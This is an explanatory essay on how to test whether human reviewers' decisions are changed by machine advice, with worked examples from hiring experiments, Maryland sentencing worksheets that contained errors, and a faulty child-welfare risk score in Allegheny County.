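# Does Advice Change the Decision? Testing Whether Human Overseers Are Influenced by What Machines Tell Them

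## What it means for advice to influence a decision

In many public and commercial decisions, a person sees a machine's output before making the final decision. Federal pretrial officers in the United States read a risk assessment before they set bail, doctors work with software that suggests tests and treatments, and hiring managers receive scores from pre-employment tests. An advisory input is any machine output, such as a recommendation, score, alert or sensor reading, that reaches the person who makes the final decision. It influences the decision if a different input, with all else the same, would have led to a different decision. Checking whether this is true is called the counterfactual test.

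Organisations often defend these arrangements by saying that a human will catch the machine's mistakes. That defence depends on the result of the test, since a person who approves whatever the machine recommends will not catch its mistakes.

Suppose two reviewers in a benefits office each agree with the software's recommendation in 95 of 100 applications. The first copies the recommendation, except in five cases where she knows the applicant and decides against it. The second reads each file without looking at the recommendation and reaches the same answer as the software 95 times. Both have an agreement rate of 95% and an override rate of 5%, so no audit of those rates could tell them apart. Now suppose the software recommends the opposite in all 100 cases. The first reviewer reverses 95 of her decisions. Her other five stay the same and now match the recommendation, so her agreement rate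 rises to 100%. The second reviewer changes no decisions, so his agreement rate falls to 5%.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure human reliance on AI, notes that a person's agreement with an AI system's output does not show how the advice affected their behaviour. Each real case has only one recommendation and one decision, so nobody can observe what the reviewer would have done under a different recommendation.

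### Potential decisions

Statisticians who study medical treatments face the same gap, because a patient either takes the drug or does not. They write down both outcomes, the one that occurs and the one that would have occurred, and ask what data could reveal about the pair. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, apply this notation to advice. Their running example, in the version of November 2026, is a manager deciding whether to hire an applicant. The software can recommend against hiring (0), recommend hiring (1) or send no recommendation. For each applicant, the manager therefore has three potential decisions, D(0), D(none) and D(1). Each is either 0 (reject) or 1 (hire), which gives eight possible patterns, and McLaughlin and Spiess sort these into four response types.

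| Response type | D(0) | D(none) | D(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Comply | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Defy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A manager who ignores the software makes the same decision whatever it recommends. One who complies follows the recommendation, and one who defies it does the opposite. Any recommendation, for or against the applicant, leads a manager of the "change" type to a different decision than she would have made without one. The types describe a response to a single applicant, so the same manager may comply for one applicant and ignore the software for another.

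McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that responses are monotonic: D(0) ≤ D(none) ≤ D(1). A recommendation to hire may turn a rejection into a hire but never a hire into a rejection, and a recommendation against hiring works the other way round. This removes the last four rows of the table. Two facts then describe the manager's behaviour towards an applicant: what she would decide if the software sent nothing, and whether she complies. If she complies and a recommendation arrives, her decision matches the recommendation. Otherwise it is D(none).

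The assumption is reasonable for most advice. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that defiance makes sense only with a badly designed tool, adversarial incentives or some perverse relation between the software's information and the manager's. The "change" pattern could arise if the software sent recommendations only about bad candidates, so that any recommendation, even a favorable one, was a bad sign. A milder form could occur in any office where staff reopen every flagged file and then find a reason to refuse.

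In the model, a manager's response to a single recommendation depends on the whole rule that produces the recommendations, which affects what "all else the same" means. For example, a tool that recommends hiring everybody soon loses its influence. Her response may also depend on the interface, how the tool was explained to her, and her experience with it. A test that reverses one recommendation in an otherwise familiar system therefore measures something different from a test in which the reviewer knows that half the recommendations are false.

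### Reversal and withholding

Researchers run the counterfactual test in two main versions, which can give different results for the same case. Reversal compares the decision made under one recommendation with the decision made under the opposite one, while withholding compares it with the decision made without any recommendation.

Suppose the manager would hire an applicant without any advice but follows the software's recommendation when she gets one, so that D(0) = 0, D(none) = 1 and D(1) = 1. The software recommends hiring and she hires. Withholding compares D(1) with D(none), which are both hires, and so detects no influence. Reversal compares D(1) with D(0), which is a rejection, and so detects influence. The applicant's job did depend on the recommendation, since the manager would have followed a mistaken recommendation to reject. Withholding misses this because the advice matched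 the decision she would have made without it.

The arithmetic behind this is short:

D(1) − D(0) = [D(1) − D(none)] + [D(none) − D(0)]

For a complying manager, the left side equals 1, and under monotonicity exactly one of the two brackets also equals 1. Withholding the recommendation tests only the bracket for the recommendation she received, so it detects less of her dependence on the software the more often the software matches what she would have decided alone. If she copies the software's recommendation for all 100 applicants, and would have made the same decision unassisted for 80 of them, withholding the recommendations changes 20 decisions, while reversing them changes all 100.

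Withholding the advice still shows what would happen if the organisation had never bought the tool, which may be all a purchaser needs to know. Reversing the advice can also miss its influence, because under the "change" pattern D(0) and D(1) are equal, so the reversal has no effect even though receiving the advice changed the decision. Reversing one input also reveals little when several inputs would each have been enough to produce the same decision, a problem that comes up again in the USS Vincennes case.

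"No recommendation" can mean that an installed tool sends nothing or that there is no tool. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish a manager's decision in the first case from her unassisted decision in the second. The two may differ. For example, an operator learns something from a warning panel that stays dark, while an operator with no panel would probably check the gauges himself. An experimenter who blanks the screen for some cases has to know which of these two conditions the blank represents. With records from real institutions, researchers can often only place bounds on the share of decisions that advice changed, as the study of bail judges shows.

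Neither version of the test shows why a decision changed. Advice can change a decision by changing beliefs, as when a doctor learns from the software that a disease is more likely than she thought. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a second way, in which the recommendation changes what the decision-maker is willing to risk. A doctor may order a test she considers unnecessary because missing a diagnosis against the software's advice would be worse for her than missing it without any advice. In the model, this makes decision-makers follow the recommendation more than they would based on its information alone. Both effects count as influence, although only the first depends much on how accurate the advice is.

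### An input that cannot change the action

The counterfactual test can also be used before a decision, to judge whether an input is worth having. In *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988) gave people a medical problem with invented diseases and asked whether the doctor should order a test called the ET scan. The patient's symptoms indicate an 80% probability of globoma. If she does not have globoma, she has popitis or flapemia. Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. The ET scan is always positive for popitis, always negative for flapemia, and positive half the time for globoma.

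Suppose that of 100 such patients, 80 have globoma, ten have popitis and ten have flapemia. The scan is positive for 40 of the globoma patients and all ten popitis patients, so 40 of the 50 positives, or 80%, have globoma. The negatives are the other 40 globoma patients and the ten with flapemia, so 80% of them have globoma too. The doctor should treat for globoma whichever result comes back, so the scan has no value for the decision even if it is free. The even split is not essential, because if all 20 of the other patients had popitis, globoma would still account for two thirds of the 60 positives.

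Many participants said they would order the scan, some even at a cost. The appeal is understandable because the scan is informative. A positive result rules out flapemia and doubles the probability of popitis from 10% to 20%, but neither result is informative enough to change the treatment.

An input without value can still influence decisions, and it can make them worse. A doctor who followed the scan in every case, treating every positive as popitis and every negative as flapemia, would treat 20 of the 100 patients correctly. A colleague who never ordered the scan would treat 80 correctly.

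*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment in which trainee teachers saw sound AI recommendations, misleading ones or none. Those who read a misleading recommendation before forming a view did worse than the group without AI, and those who saw sound recommendations did better. Writing down a judgment first helped mainly when the recommendation was wrong. The group without AI followed a somewhat different procedure, so comparisons with it are rough and do not isolate the effect of the advice.

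### Influence and discernment

An organisation mostly wants discernment from a reviewer, which is how much more often she accepts advice when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of right recommendations and 90% of wrong ones, so her discernment is five percentage points. If the software is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, she accepts 855 of those recommendations and 90 of the 100 wrong ones, for an agreement rate of 94.5%. She overrides the software 55 times, rejecting right advice in 45 cases and wrong advice in ten. If the decision is yes-or-no, she ends up right in 865 cases, compared with 900 for the software alone.

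A second reviewer also accepts 95% of the right recommendations but only 40% of the wrong ones. His agreement rate is lower, at 89.5%, and he is right 915 times.

Acceptance rates alone do not show how far the advice is steering the first reviewer. The files that mislead the software may mislead her as well, in which case she could "accept" 90% of its errors without having read one recommendation. The ambiguity goes away if chance decides which recommendations are wrong, for instance because an experimenter reverses correct ones at random. The cases under right and wrong advice are then alike on average, and one can solve for her behaviour. Let *c* be the share of cases in which she complies. In the remaining cases she ignores the advice, and let *g* be the share of all cases in which she does so and decides correctly, *b* the share in which she does so and decides wrongly. Under monotonicity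 these are the only possibilities, so:

- *c* + *g* + *b* = 1
- acceptance of right advice: *c* + *g* = 0.95
- acceptance of wrong advice: *c* + *b* = 0.90

Adding the last two lines and subtracting the first gives *c* = 0.85, so *g* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05. The advice determines her decision in 85% of cases. Her discernment, *g* − *b*, comes from the other 15%, where she is right twice as often as she is wrong. It cannot exceed 15 points while she complies that often. A reviewer who never looked at the recommendations and was right 95% of the time would accept 95% of the correct recommendations and 5% of the incorrect ones, giving *c* = 0 and a discernment of 90 points.

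Exposure to bad advice does not by itself teach people to tell good advice from bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), how much participants relied on an advisor was unrelated to the advisor's quality when they received no feedback on their answers. Even participants who learned whom to rely on could not tell whether a model's false claims were mistakes or the result of instructions to mislead, which the models had every time.

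### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the established term for following a machine's output, or treating its lack of output as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. A reviewer who accepts a false recommendation does not show this bias if nobody in her position could have seen that it was false. The bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts wrongly because she follows the machine's output, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's "correction" of a properly spelt word. In an omission error, she fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when the writer misses a misspelling that the program did not underline. Omission errors are harder to find in records because the machine produced no output for anyone to agree with.

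Algorithm aversion is giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than the same advice from a person. Showing the first requires a benchmark for how much weight the advice deserved, given what the person already knew. The second can be shown with a counterfactual test that presents identical advice, labeled as coming from either a person or a machine. A high override rate establishes neither, because a reviewer may have information the software lacks. A reviewer can also err in both directions, as did the woman who let 90 errors through and rejected 45 sound recommendations.

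*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses "over-reliance" to mean accepting incorrect AI advice and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting correct advice. People who always follow a very accurate system will score well, but the paper treats this as mere compliance because they have not distinguished good advice from bad.

### The overseer's influence

We can also test the overseer's influence by asking whether the outcome would have been different if the overseer had been absent or had judged otherwise. These two standards can give different results. A clerk who signs everything has no influence by the first standard, because the software's recommendation would have taken effect without him. He does have influence by the second, because he could have changed the outcome by refusing to sign, even though he never does. Laws that require a human to take part in automated decisions have to choose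 between these standards, or something near them.

In the notation above, a complying reviewer's decision equals the recommendation, so removing her would change nothing. Her presence can matter only when she ignores the advice and her own view differs from it. This is why, as with his copying colleague, removing the independent reviewer in the benefits office would not change the outcome in the 95 cases where he and the software agree. His value shows only when the software errs, so it is hard to see in a period with few errors.

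McLaughlin and Spiess measure the human contribution with what they call the response effect. When a case comes with a recommendation, this is the average difference between the outcome of the person's decision and the outcome of carrying out the recommendation directly. When a case has no recommendation, the comparison is with the unassisted decision. They estimated the effect in an online hiring game in which 1,083 participants each judged 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, and the software had access to the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone would have let a rational agent decide correctly 76% of the time.

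With no recommendations, participants were right in 69.5% of cases. One group received recommendations from an algorithm designed to be as accurate as possible on its own. They overrode it in 19.7% of cases and were right in 76.2%, about the same as if they had always followed it, because their good and bad overrides cancelled out. A second algorithm ignored the engineering applicants, who were all good and whom participants could recognise without help, and gave the best advice for everyone else. Participants overrode it more often, in 25.6% of cases, and were right in 81.6%, better than either people or software alone.

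The best result therefore came with a high override rate, but a substantial override rate also came with no net contribution. Both results come from a stylised game in which participants could see exactly how the recommendations were produced, which few real reviewers can do. Other research gives little reason to expect that adding a person will automatically improve decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that reported the accuracy of people alone, algorithms alone, and people with algorithmic help. People with algorithmic help were the most accurate in 16 of them.

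### Asking people what influenced them

The easiest way to learn whether advice influenced someone is to ask them. Much of the doubt about such answers goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In its best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when the interviewer asked about it directly.

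A less famous study in the same article comes closer to the situation of a person receiving advice. Sixty students estimated how University of Michigan students had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one "randomly chosen" participant had acted. In some experiments this information moved their estimates strongly towards that participant's behavior, and in others it had no effect. The students reported moderate use of it throughout, so nobody could tell from their reports where it had mattered.

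Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people base such answers on a general theory of what tends to affect decisions of that kind, because they do not observe the cause of their own decision. In an experiment that fits this explanation, readers of a grim passage from a novel said that a particular description had made it more moving, and readers who saw the passage without the description predicted that it would. Removing the description made no detectable difference. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves, and that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

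Later critics have narrowed the conclusion. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) proposes a framework for evaluating claims that unconscious factors drive choices, and the stocking study fails at least one of its criteria. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study examines whether people know the causes of their decision process, not whether they can introspect the process itself. The objection has some merit. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that shoppers may hold off from choosing the first items they see, and a shopper who compared the pairs one by one and liked the last could describe that quite accurately while denying that position had any effect. But the objection gives little reason to trust such reports in the counterfactual test, which is about causes.

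The strongest evidence on the other side is in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting statistical models to the choices. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered those correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than paid observers who had seen all their choices, so they were doing more than inferring their reasons from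 their behaviour.

A person choosing a home deliberately weighs kitchen quality and traffic noise. A recommendation may work differently, by setting a starting point or directing attention. The studies of AI advice are less encouraging. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with an accurate algorithm and a biased one, and said that the accurate one had influenced them more. But measurements showed that the biased algorithm had made them more biased by just as much as the accurate one had made them more accurate.

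Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate products before and after reading an AI summary of customer reviews, so they could compare each shift in rating with the participant's own account of it. Participants often underestimated the summary's influence. They consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes shifted their judgments more. If reviewers of official decisions err in the same direction, their claims to have decided independently deserve more suspicion than their admissions that they followed the advice.

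People's own reports of how much they followed advice still provide some information. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants who more readily accepted biased advice also tended to say that they had followed the AI more, with a correlation of 0.49. This correlation is enough to identify the more compliant members of a group, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between them and does not show whether advice changed any particular decision.

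## Maryland judges and miscalculated sentencing recommendations

When Maryland circuit court judges sentence someone, they have a worksheet with a recommended range of punishment. A state commission publishes the rules for computing the range, and state law lets judges depart from the range. In the early 2000s, about one worksheet in ten contained a mistake, so some judges saw a recommendation that the rules did not support. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) used these mistakes to measure how much the recommendations influenced sentences.

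Agreement and override rates could not have shown whether the recommendations influenced judges. The guidelines were based on past sentencing in Maryland, so judges would often choose sentences near the recommended range without looking at it. Almost half of all sentences fell below the recommended minimum, but the judges who gave them could still have been relying on it, since a judge who always goes six months under the minimum is following it closely.

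### How the worksheet produced a recommendation

The 2008 edition of the Maryland State Commission on Criminal Sentencing Policy's *Maryland Sentencing Guidelines Manual*, published a few years after the sentences in the study, explains how to calculate the recommended sentence. For a drug or property offence, the person completing the worksheet looks up how serious the offence is and adds up points for the offender's history, such as earlier convictions and violations of parole. A grid has a row for each level of seriousness and a column for each offender score, and the cell where they meet gives the recommended range. For a violent offence, the person also adds up points for the victim's injuries, the use of a weapon and the victim's vulnerability, and uses a grid about twice as large.

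Suppose a man with a minor criminal record commits a drug offence in category III-B while on probation. He gets one point for the record and one for being on probation, and the cell for two points gives 18 months to four years. The next cell to the right gives three to seven years. If the person filling in the form reads one column too far, the midpoint of the recommendation rises from 33 months to 60.

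Prosecutors completed 56% of the worksheets in the study, and probation agents completed most of the rest, bringing the combined share to over 90%. Under the 2008 rules, both sides receive a copy of the worksheet before sentencing, and the judge must check it for accuracy. Many errors still went uncorrected. One Baltimore public defender recalled noticing about one error a year.

Bushway and colleagues took 17,052 sentences for single offences from July 2001 to 2004 and recomputed each recommendation from the facts on the same form. They found 1,714 errors. In 1,588 cases someone had miscopied the range from the grid, in 100 they had used the wrong seriousness score, and in 26 they had made an arithmetic mistake. The recommendation was too high in 936 cases, by a median of 12 months, and too low in 778, by a median of 10.7 months. These errors were large compared with the median correct recommendation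 of 24 months.

The commission's executive director reviewed a random sample of 100 errors. He disagreed about 11, and another 20 were impossible to settle. The researchers then tightened their criteria. A later count supports the overall rate. *Improving Judicial Administration Through Implementation of an Automated Sentencing Guidelines System* (Fox, Yamagata and colleagues, 2016) reports that 27 of the 186 worksheets one Maryland court submitted over six months in 2011 contained calculation errors, most often because someone had picked the wrong cell.

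### Separating influence from agreement

Two hypothetical men have the same offence and record, and the correct recommendation for each is 33 months, but a copying error raises the second man's to 60. If judges ignored the worksheet or always caught its mistakes, men with such errors would receive the same sentences on average as men with correct worksheets. If their sentences are longer on average, the errors lengthened them. This comparison works because the copying errors changed recommendations roughly at random, as an experimenter would. Like reversal, it doesn't show what judges would do without guidelines.

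Few real cases pair up so neatly, so Bushway and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how much each part of the recommendation contributes to the sentence while holding the other recorded features of the case constant. In simplified form:

Sentence in days = *a* × (correct recommendation) + *h* × (months wrongly added) − *l* × (months wrongly left out) + other features of the case

One feature is the midpoint of the recommended sentencing range, in months. The others include the defendant's age and race, the court, the date, whether there was a plea bargain, and the job of the person who filled in the form.

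The coefficient *a* combines any influence of the recommendation with the effect of the crime's severity, because a higher correct recommendation also signals a worse crime, which the judge would punish more heavily anyway. The coefficients *h* and *l* isolate the recommendation's influence, because a miscopied number contains no information about the crime. Both would be zero if the worksheet had no influence, and both would equal *a* if judges followed whatever number was in front of them.

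### Were the errors unrelated to the case?

This reasoning fails if the mistakes occurred in cases that would have ended in unusual sentences anyway. The raw figures give some cause for concern. Plea bargains settled 79.6% of the cases with recommendations that were too high and 70.5% of the cases with correct ones. Black defendants made up 77.9% of the first group and 69.7% of the second.

Much of this disappears when the researchers compare cases of the same type from the same courts. Black defendants were then no more likely to have an inflated recommendation, and for drug and property offences they were slightly less likely. Inflated recommendations were still 2.4 percentage points more common in drug cases that ended in a plea bargain. Serious cases also had fewer upward errors and more downward errors. Careless reading would produce roughly this pattern, because near the top of the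 grid there are more lower values than higher ones to pick by mistake. The regression accounts for both patterns by controlling for the plea and the correct recommendation. A joint test found no significant difference between cases with and without errors (p = 0.22), although this does not prove that the errors were random.

The people who filled in the forms had reasons to cheat, so the direction of their errors could help show whether they made them deliberately. A prosecutor who wanted harsher sentences would make errors upwards, but prosecutors' errors in drug cases leaned downwards if anything. Public defenders, who completed about 3% of the forms, made more errors in drug cases than probation agents did, but these were split almost equally between the two directions, which looks like inexperience. Errors were also rarer for offences that a court handled often, as one would expect if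 people learned the form by using it.

### What the errors did to sentences

The table shows the estimated change in the sentence, in days, for each month of the recommendation, with standard errors in brackets.

| Type of offence | Each month correctly recommended | Each month wrongly added | Each month wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | +11.8 (2.5) | +6.1 (1.0) | −6.7 (3.1) |
| Violent | +21.5 (1.6) | +12.6 (2.5) | −21.7 (1.2) |
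| Property | +13.0 (0.9) | +0.5 (1.3) | −2.1 (6.3) |

In drug cases, each month added to or subtracted from the recommendation by mistake changed the sentence a little over half as much as a month of correctly calculated difference. The man whose worksheet showed 60 months instead of 33 would get about 164 extra days. A man who correctly belonged in the 60-month cell would get about 319 more days than one who belonged in the 33-month cell. Roughly half of the apparent agreement between judges and guidelines therefore came from the guidelines' influence. The rest came from judges and guidelines responding to the same facts, or from judges noticing mistakes.

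In violent cases, judges discounted recommendations that were too high, but a recommendation that was too low shortened the sentence by as much as a correct recommendation of the same length would have. A year wrongly added to the recommendation lengthened the sentence by about 151 days, while a year wrongly left out shortened it by about 260. Bushway and colleagues suggest that courts are reluctant to impose a sentence that seems too long and defer more readily to a lenient recommendation.

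The evidence for the asymmetry is weaker than its small p-value (0.0037) suggests. Among violent cases that ended in plea bargains, a month wrongly added to the recommendation lengthened the sentence by 14.2 days and a month wrongly left out shortened it by 13.9 days, so there was almost no asymmetry. The result therefore depends on the cases without plea bargains, which made up only about 35 of the 132 violent cases where the recommendation was too low.

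For property offences, the researchers found no effect from recommendations that were too high or too low. The evidence is good for those that were too high, where an effect larger than about three days per month is unlikely. It is much weaker for those that were too low, because the margin of error ranges from no effect to the full effect of a correct recommendation.

These averages don't show how individual judges behaved. An effect of one half could mean that every judge moved halfway towards the mistaken number, or that half of them followed it completely and half ignored it. The data do not identify the judges, so nobody can sort them into the response types of the previous section. A judge who noticed a mistake could have the worksheet corrected, and the case would not count as an error. The estimates therefore cover only mistakes that stayed on the form, and probably overstate the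 influence of mistakes in general.

In drug cases with inflated recommendations, each mistaken month had only slightly less effect on the sentence as the error grew, although a larger drop might be expected if judges caught the largest errors. For recommendations that were too low, the estimates suggest that each mistaken month had more effect as the error grew.

### Could some errors have been bargains?

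Bushway and colleagues worried that some of the apparent errors were deliberate. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer might agree on a lesser charge in return for a longer sentence, then write a range on the worksheet to match. The sentence would then have determined the recommendation, but in the regression the recommendation would appear to have influenced the sentence. Maryland also allows plea agreements that bind the court, so in some cases the judge did not choose the sentence.

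To test this, the researchers randomly picked about 1,750 worksheets without errors and treated part of each recommendation as if it were a mistake. Because these recommendations were correct, sentences should have tracked the invented errors as closely as they tracked the rest of the recommendation. They did, within the margin of error, but sentences in drug cases tracked the real errors only about half as closely. The researchers conclude that the real errors were not simply negotiated recommendations.

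The test cannot rule out that some inflated recommendations reflected plea bargains and judges ignored the rest. If half of the inflated drug recommendations were bargains, with sentences matching them at the full 11.8 days per added month, and the other half had no effect, the average would be 5.9 days, close to the overall drug estimate of 6.1. But bargaining should make the effect larger in cases that ended in a plea, and in drug cases the effect was smaller in those cases, at 4.3 days. For violent offences it was slightly larger in plea cases, so bargaining remains a somewhat plausible explanation for those offences.

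### Experience

Recommendations influenced judges most in cases of violent offences, which were half as common as drug offences and had the most complicated worksheet. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of people for selling drugs has a good idea of the usual punishment before looking at the worksheet. A judge with less experience of an offence has more reason to rely on the recommendation and is less likely to notice that it is wrong.

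However, the frequency of similar cases in the circuit court cannot explain the property results. Judges seem to have disregarded mistaken recommendations for property offences, even though the average property offence had only ten similar cases in the same court that year, compared with 13 for violent offences and 297 for drug offences. Bushway and colleagues answer that many circuit judges previously served in the lower district courts, where property crime is a large part of the work. This is plausible, but their data did not include judges' careers.

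They also asked whether a mistake mattered less for the more common offences within each type. The results were mostly too imprecise to use. In one of the few clear estimates, for violent cases with low recommendations, sentences followed mistakes more closely when the offence was more common, and the researchers call the overall support for learning mixed. The evidence that experience matters therefore comes largely from comparing three types of crime that also differ in other ways. Still, judges in the same courts responded very differently to the same form depending on the crime, which is a good reason not to describe a reviewer's reliance on advice as a fixed trait.

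### Parole boards

A parole board, which also has the worksheet on file, may release a prisoner before the sentence ends. The researchers had data on time served for 8,184 of the sentences. In drug cases, each month wrongly added to the recommendation led to about three more days served, half its effect on sentence length. In violent and property cases, they found no reliable effect on time served.

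Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in the journal version of *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, conclude that parole boards counteract the influence that remains, but the direct evidence is thin. Among people with equal sentences for violent crimes, those whose recommendations had been too high served somewhat less time and those whose recommendations had been too low served somewhat more. This pattern is consistent with boards correcting the courts, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the working paper calls this evidence "far from conclusive". Boards also know how a prisoner has behaved, and might reach the same result by relying on that and ignoring the worksheet.

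### From worksheets to software

People computed these recommendations, which limits what the study implies about machines. The judges' position is still comparable to that of a person overseeing a machine. They had full authority to disregard the recommendation, and the facts needed to check it were on the same page, but wrong recommendations still influenced their sentences in drug and violent cases.

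The size of the effect may not carry over to machine advice. A judge could check a worksheet against a one-page grid, while the user of a statistical model often has no way to recompute its score. Judges may also have followed the guidelines because they were state sentencing policy, which few software predictions are. Or they may have distrusted a form because a prosecutor had filled it in. Copying errors occur more or less at random across cases, but a model may err on the same cases as the judge, so her response to copying errors does not show how often she would catch a model's mistakes.

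Maryland has since automated the calculation. According to the Maryland State Commission on Criminal Sentencing Policy's *About MAGS*, a prosecutor or probation agent now enters the facts and software presents the range, and the last circuit court adopted the system in October 2019. Fox and colleagues report that in the pilot court automatic calculation prevented every kind of error they had counted in the paper system. It does not prevent errors in the facts entered, such as an earlier conviction that a prosecutor leaves out. Bushway and colleagues took the recorded facts as given, so their method would miss such errors too. Similar accidental evidence now has to come from faults in the software itself, such as the one that showed child-welfare staff the wrong risk scores.

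## Child-welfare screeners and a risk score shown wrongly

In August 2016, the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using software that scores how likely a child is to come to the attention of the child-welfare system again. For about two and a half years, a fault in the software gave the staff wrong scores without their knowledge. Researchers later calculated the correct scores, as others had done with Maryland's worksheets, and compared them with the scores the staff had seen. The staff did not follow the wrong scores blindly, but it is much harder to tell whether they corrected the scores or made little use of them.

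### The tool and its approval rule

When someone phones the hotline about a child, a call screener decides whether to send the referral for county investigation ("screen it in") or close it ("screen it out"). The screener takes the call, can look up the family in the county's records, and enters the details of the referral before the risk score appears.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses hundreds of items in the records, including earlier welfare referrals and criminal histories, into one number from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the two statistical models behind that number. One predicts whether the county will place the child outside the home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. Each prediction becomes a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score that either model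 gives to any child in the referral.

If any child has a placement score of 18 or more, the tool labels the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, the screener can still screen the referral out with a supervisor's approval. A score of 19 from the model that predicts another report does not by itself trigger the label.

The score does not directly measure danger, even when the software works. Later versions of the tool dropped the model that predicted new reports. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score from that model could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Below, the "correct" score means the number the tool would have produced from the right data.

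### Zeros in place of records

The tool queries the county's databases while the screener handles the referral. A fault made some queries return zero when the records held a different value, so the tool could treat a family with several earlier referrals as having none. The records were correct, and screeners could open them in a program called ClientView. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners were unaware of it.

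Most of the shown scores were equal or close to the correct ones, but the errors leaned low. A second paper by the 2020 team, published in 2022 under the same main title, gives the counts for 10,946 referrals that screeners handled between August 2016 and December 2017. In the data of Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the shown score was too low in 53% of referrals, right in 22% and too high in 24%. Small errors mattered most near the threshold for the flag:

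| | Flag shown | No flag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score required a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score required no flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The software therefore left out more than two thirds of the flags it should have shown, and rarely showed one by mistake.

The two scores can differ even without the fault, because staff sometimes learn later that a different adult was responsible and the recalculated score uses that newer information. The researchers expect that this mattered much less than the zeros. But an investigation is one way staff learn such things, so the recalculated score may partly reflect the decision it is meant to help evaluate.

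### What the screeners did

De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded referrals that the county had to investigate by law and referrals about families already under investigation. Screeners had a choice in the remaining 11,802 referrals.

The tool, introduced in August 2016, changed screeners' decisions. Among referrals whose correct score made screening in mandatory, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%. The overall rate stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many referrals as it has staff for. Screeners therefore screened in a smaller share of lower-scoring referrals.

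Screeners did not always follow the tool. They screened in 66% of the referrals that it showed as mandatory, and 57% of those that it had flagged in error. The two rates would have been about equal if screeners couldn't tell right flags from wrong ones, so the gap suggests that they sometimes could. This evidence is weak if the 57% is based on about as many wrongly flagged referrals as the 41 in the 2022 data. With 41 cases, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be 66%.

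Much more evidence comes from scores that were too low. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, screeners screened in almost 60% of the referrals that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. Referrals that should have carried the flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was shown, even when the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low. Overall, decisions tracked the correct score, which no screener had seen, more closely than they tracked the score shown.

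### Three explanations

The tool changed screeners' decisions, yet those decisions followed the correct score, which nobody saw. They followed it partly because the score summarises records that screeners could read, and they had done so before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the correct score and the screening-in rate before August 2016, and 0.98 afterwards. A match with the correct score therefore does not prove that anyone corrected the wrong one.

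De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners did correct it. They think a screener who sees a 12 beside a file full of earlier referrals decides that the family is at higher risk than the score indicates. The investigations that followed support the screeners' judgment. Among screened-in referrals with shown scores of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

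But a screener who never looked at the score would have produced the same pattern, because the underestimated referrals had more in their files and so more reason to be screened in. The change in screening in August 2016 weakens this explanation. Fogliato and colleagues compared 2015 with the first half of 2016 and found similar screening at every score, so the shift was not part of an older trend.

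The approval rule could explain the shift even if screeners ignored the scores. They need a supervisor's approval to screen out a flagged referral, and a busy screener might prefer to send it for investigation. However, the fault hid most of the flags. In the 2022 data, only 31% of the referrals that should have had a flag showed one, yet the screening-in rate for the whole group rose from 65% to 77%. For the flags alone to produce that 12-point rise, they would have had to raise the rate among the referrals that showed them by about 38 points. After the tool arrived, referrals in this group had about the same rate whether or not they showed a flag, so those that showed one would have had to start at about 39% while the rest were already at 77%. Nothing in the studies suggests such a gap. The rule may have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

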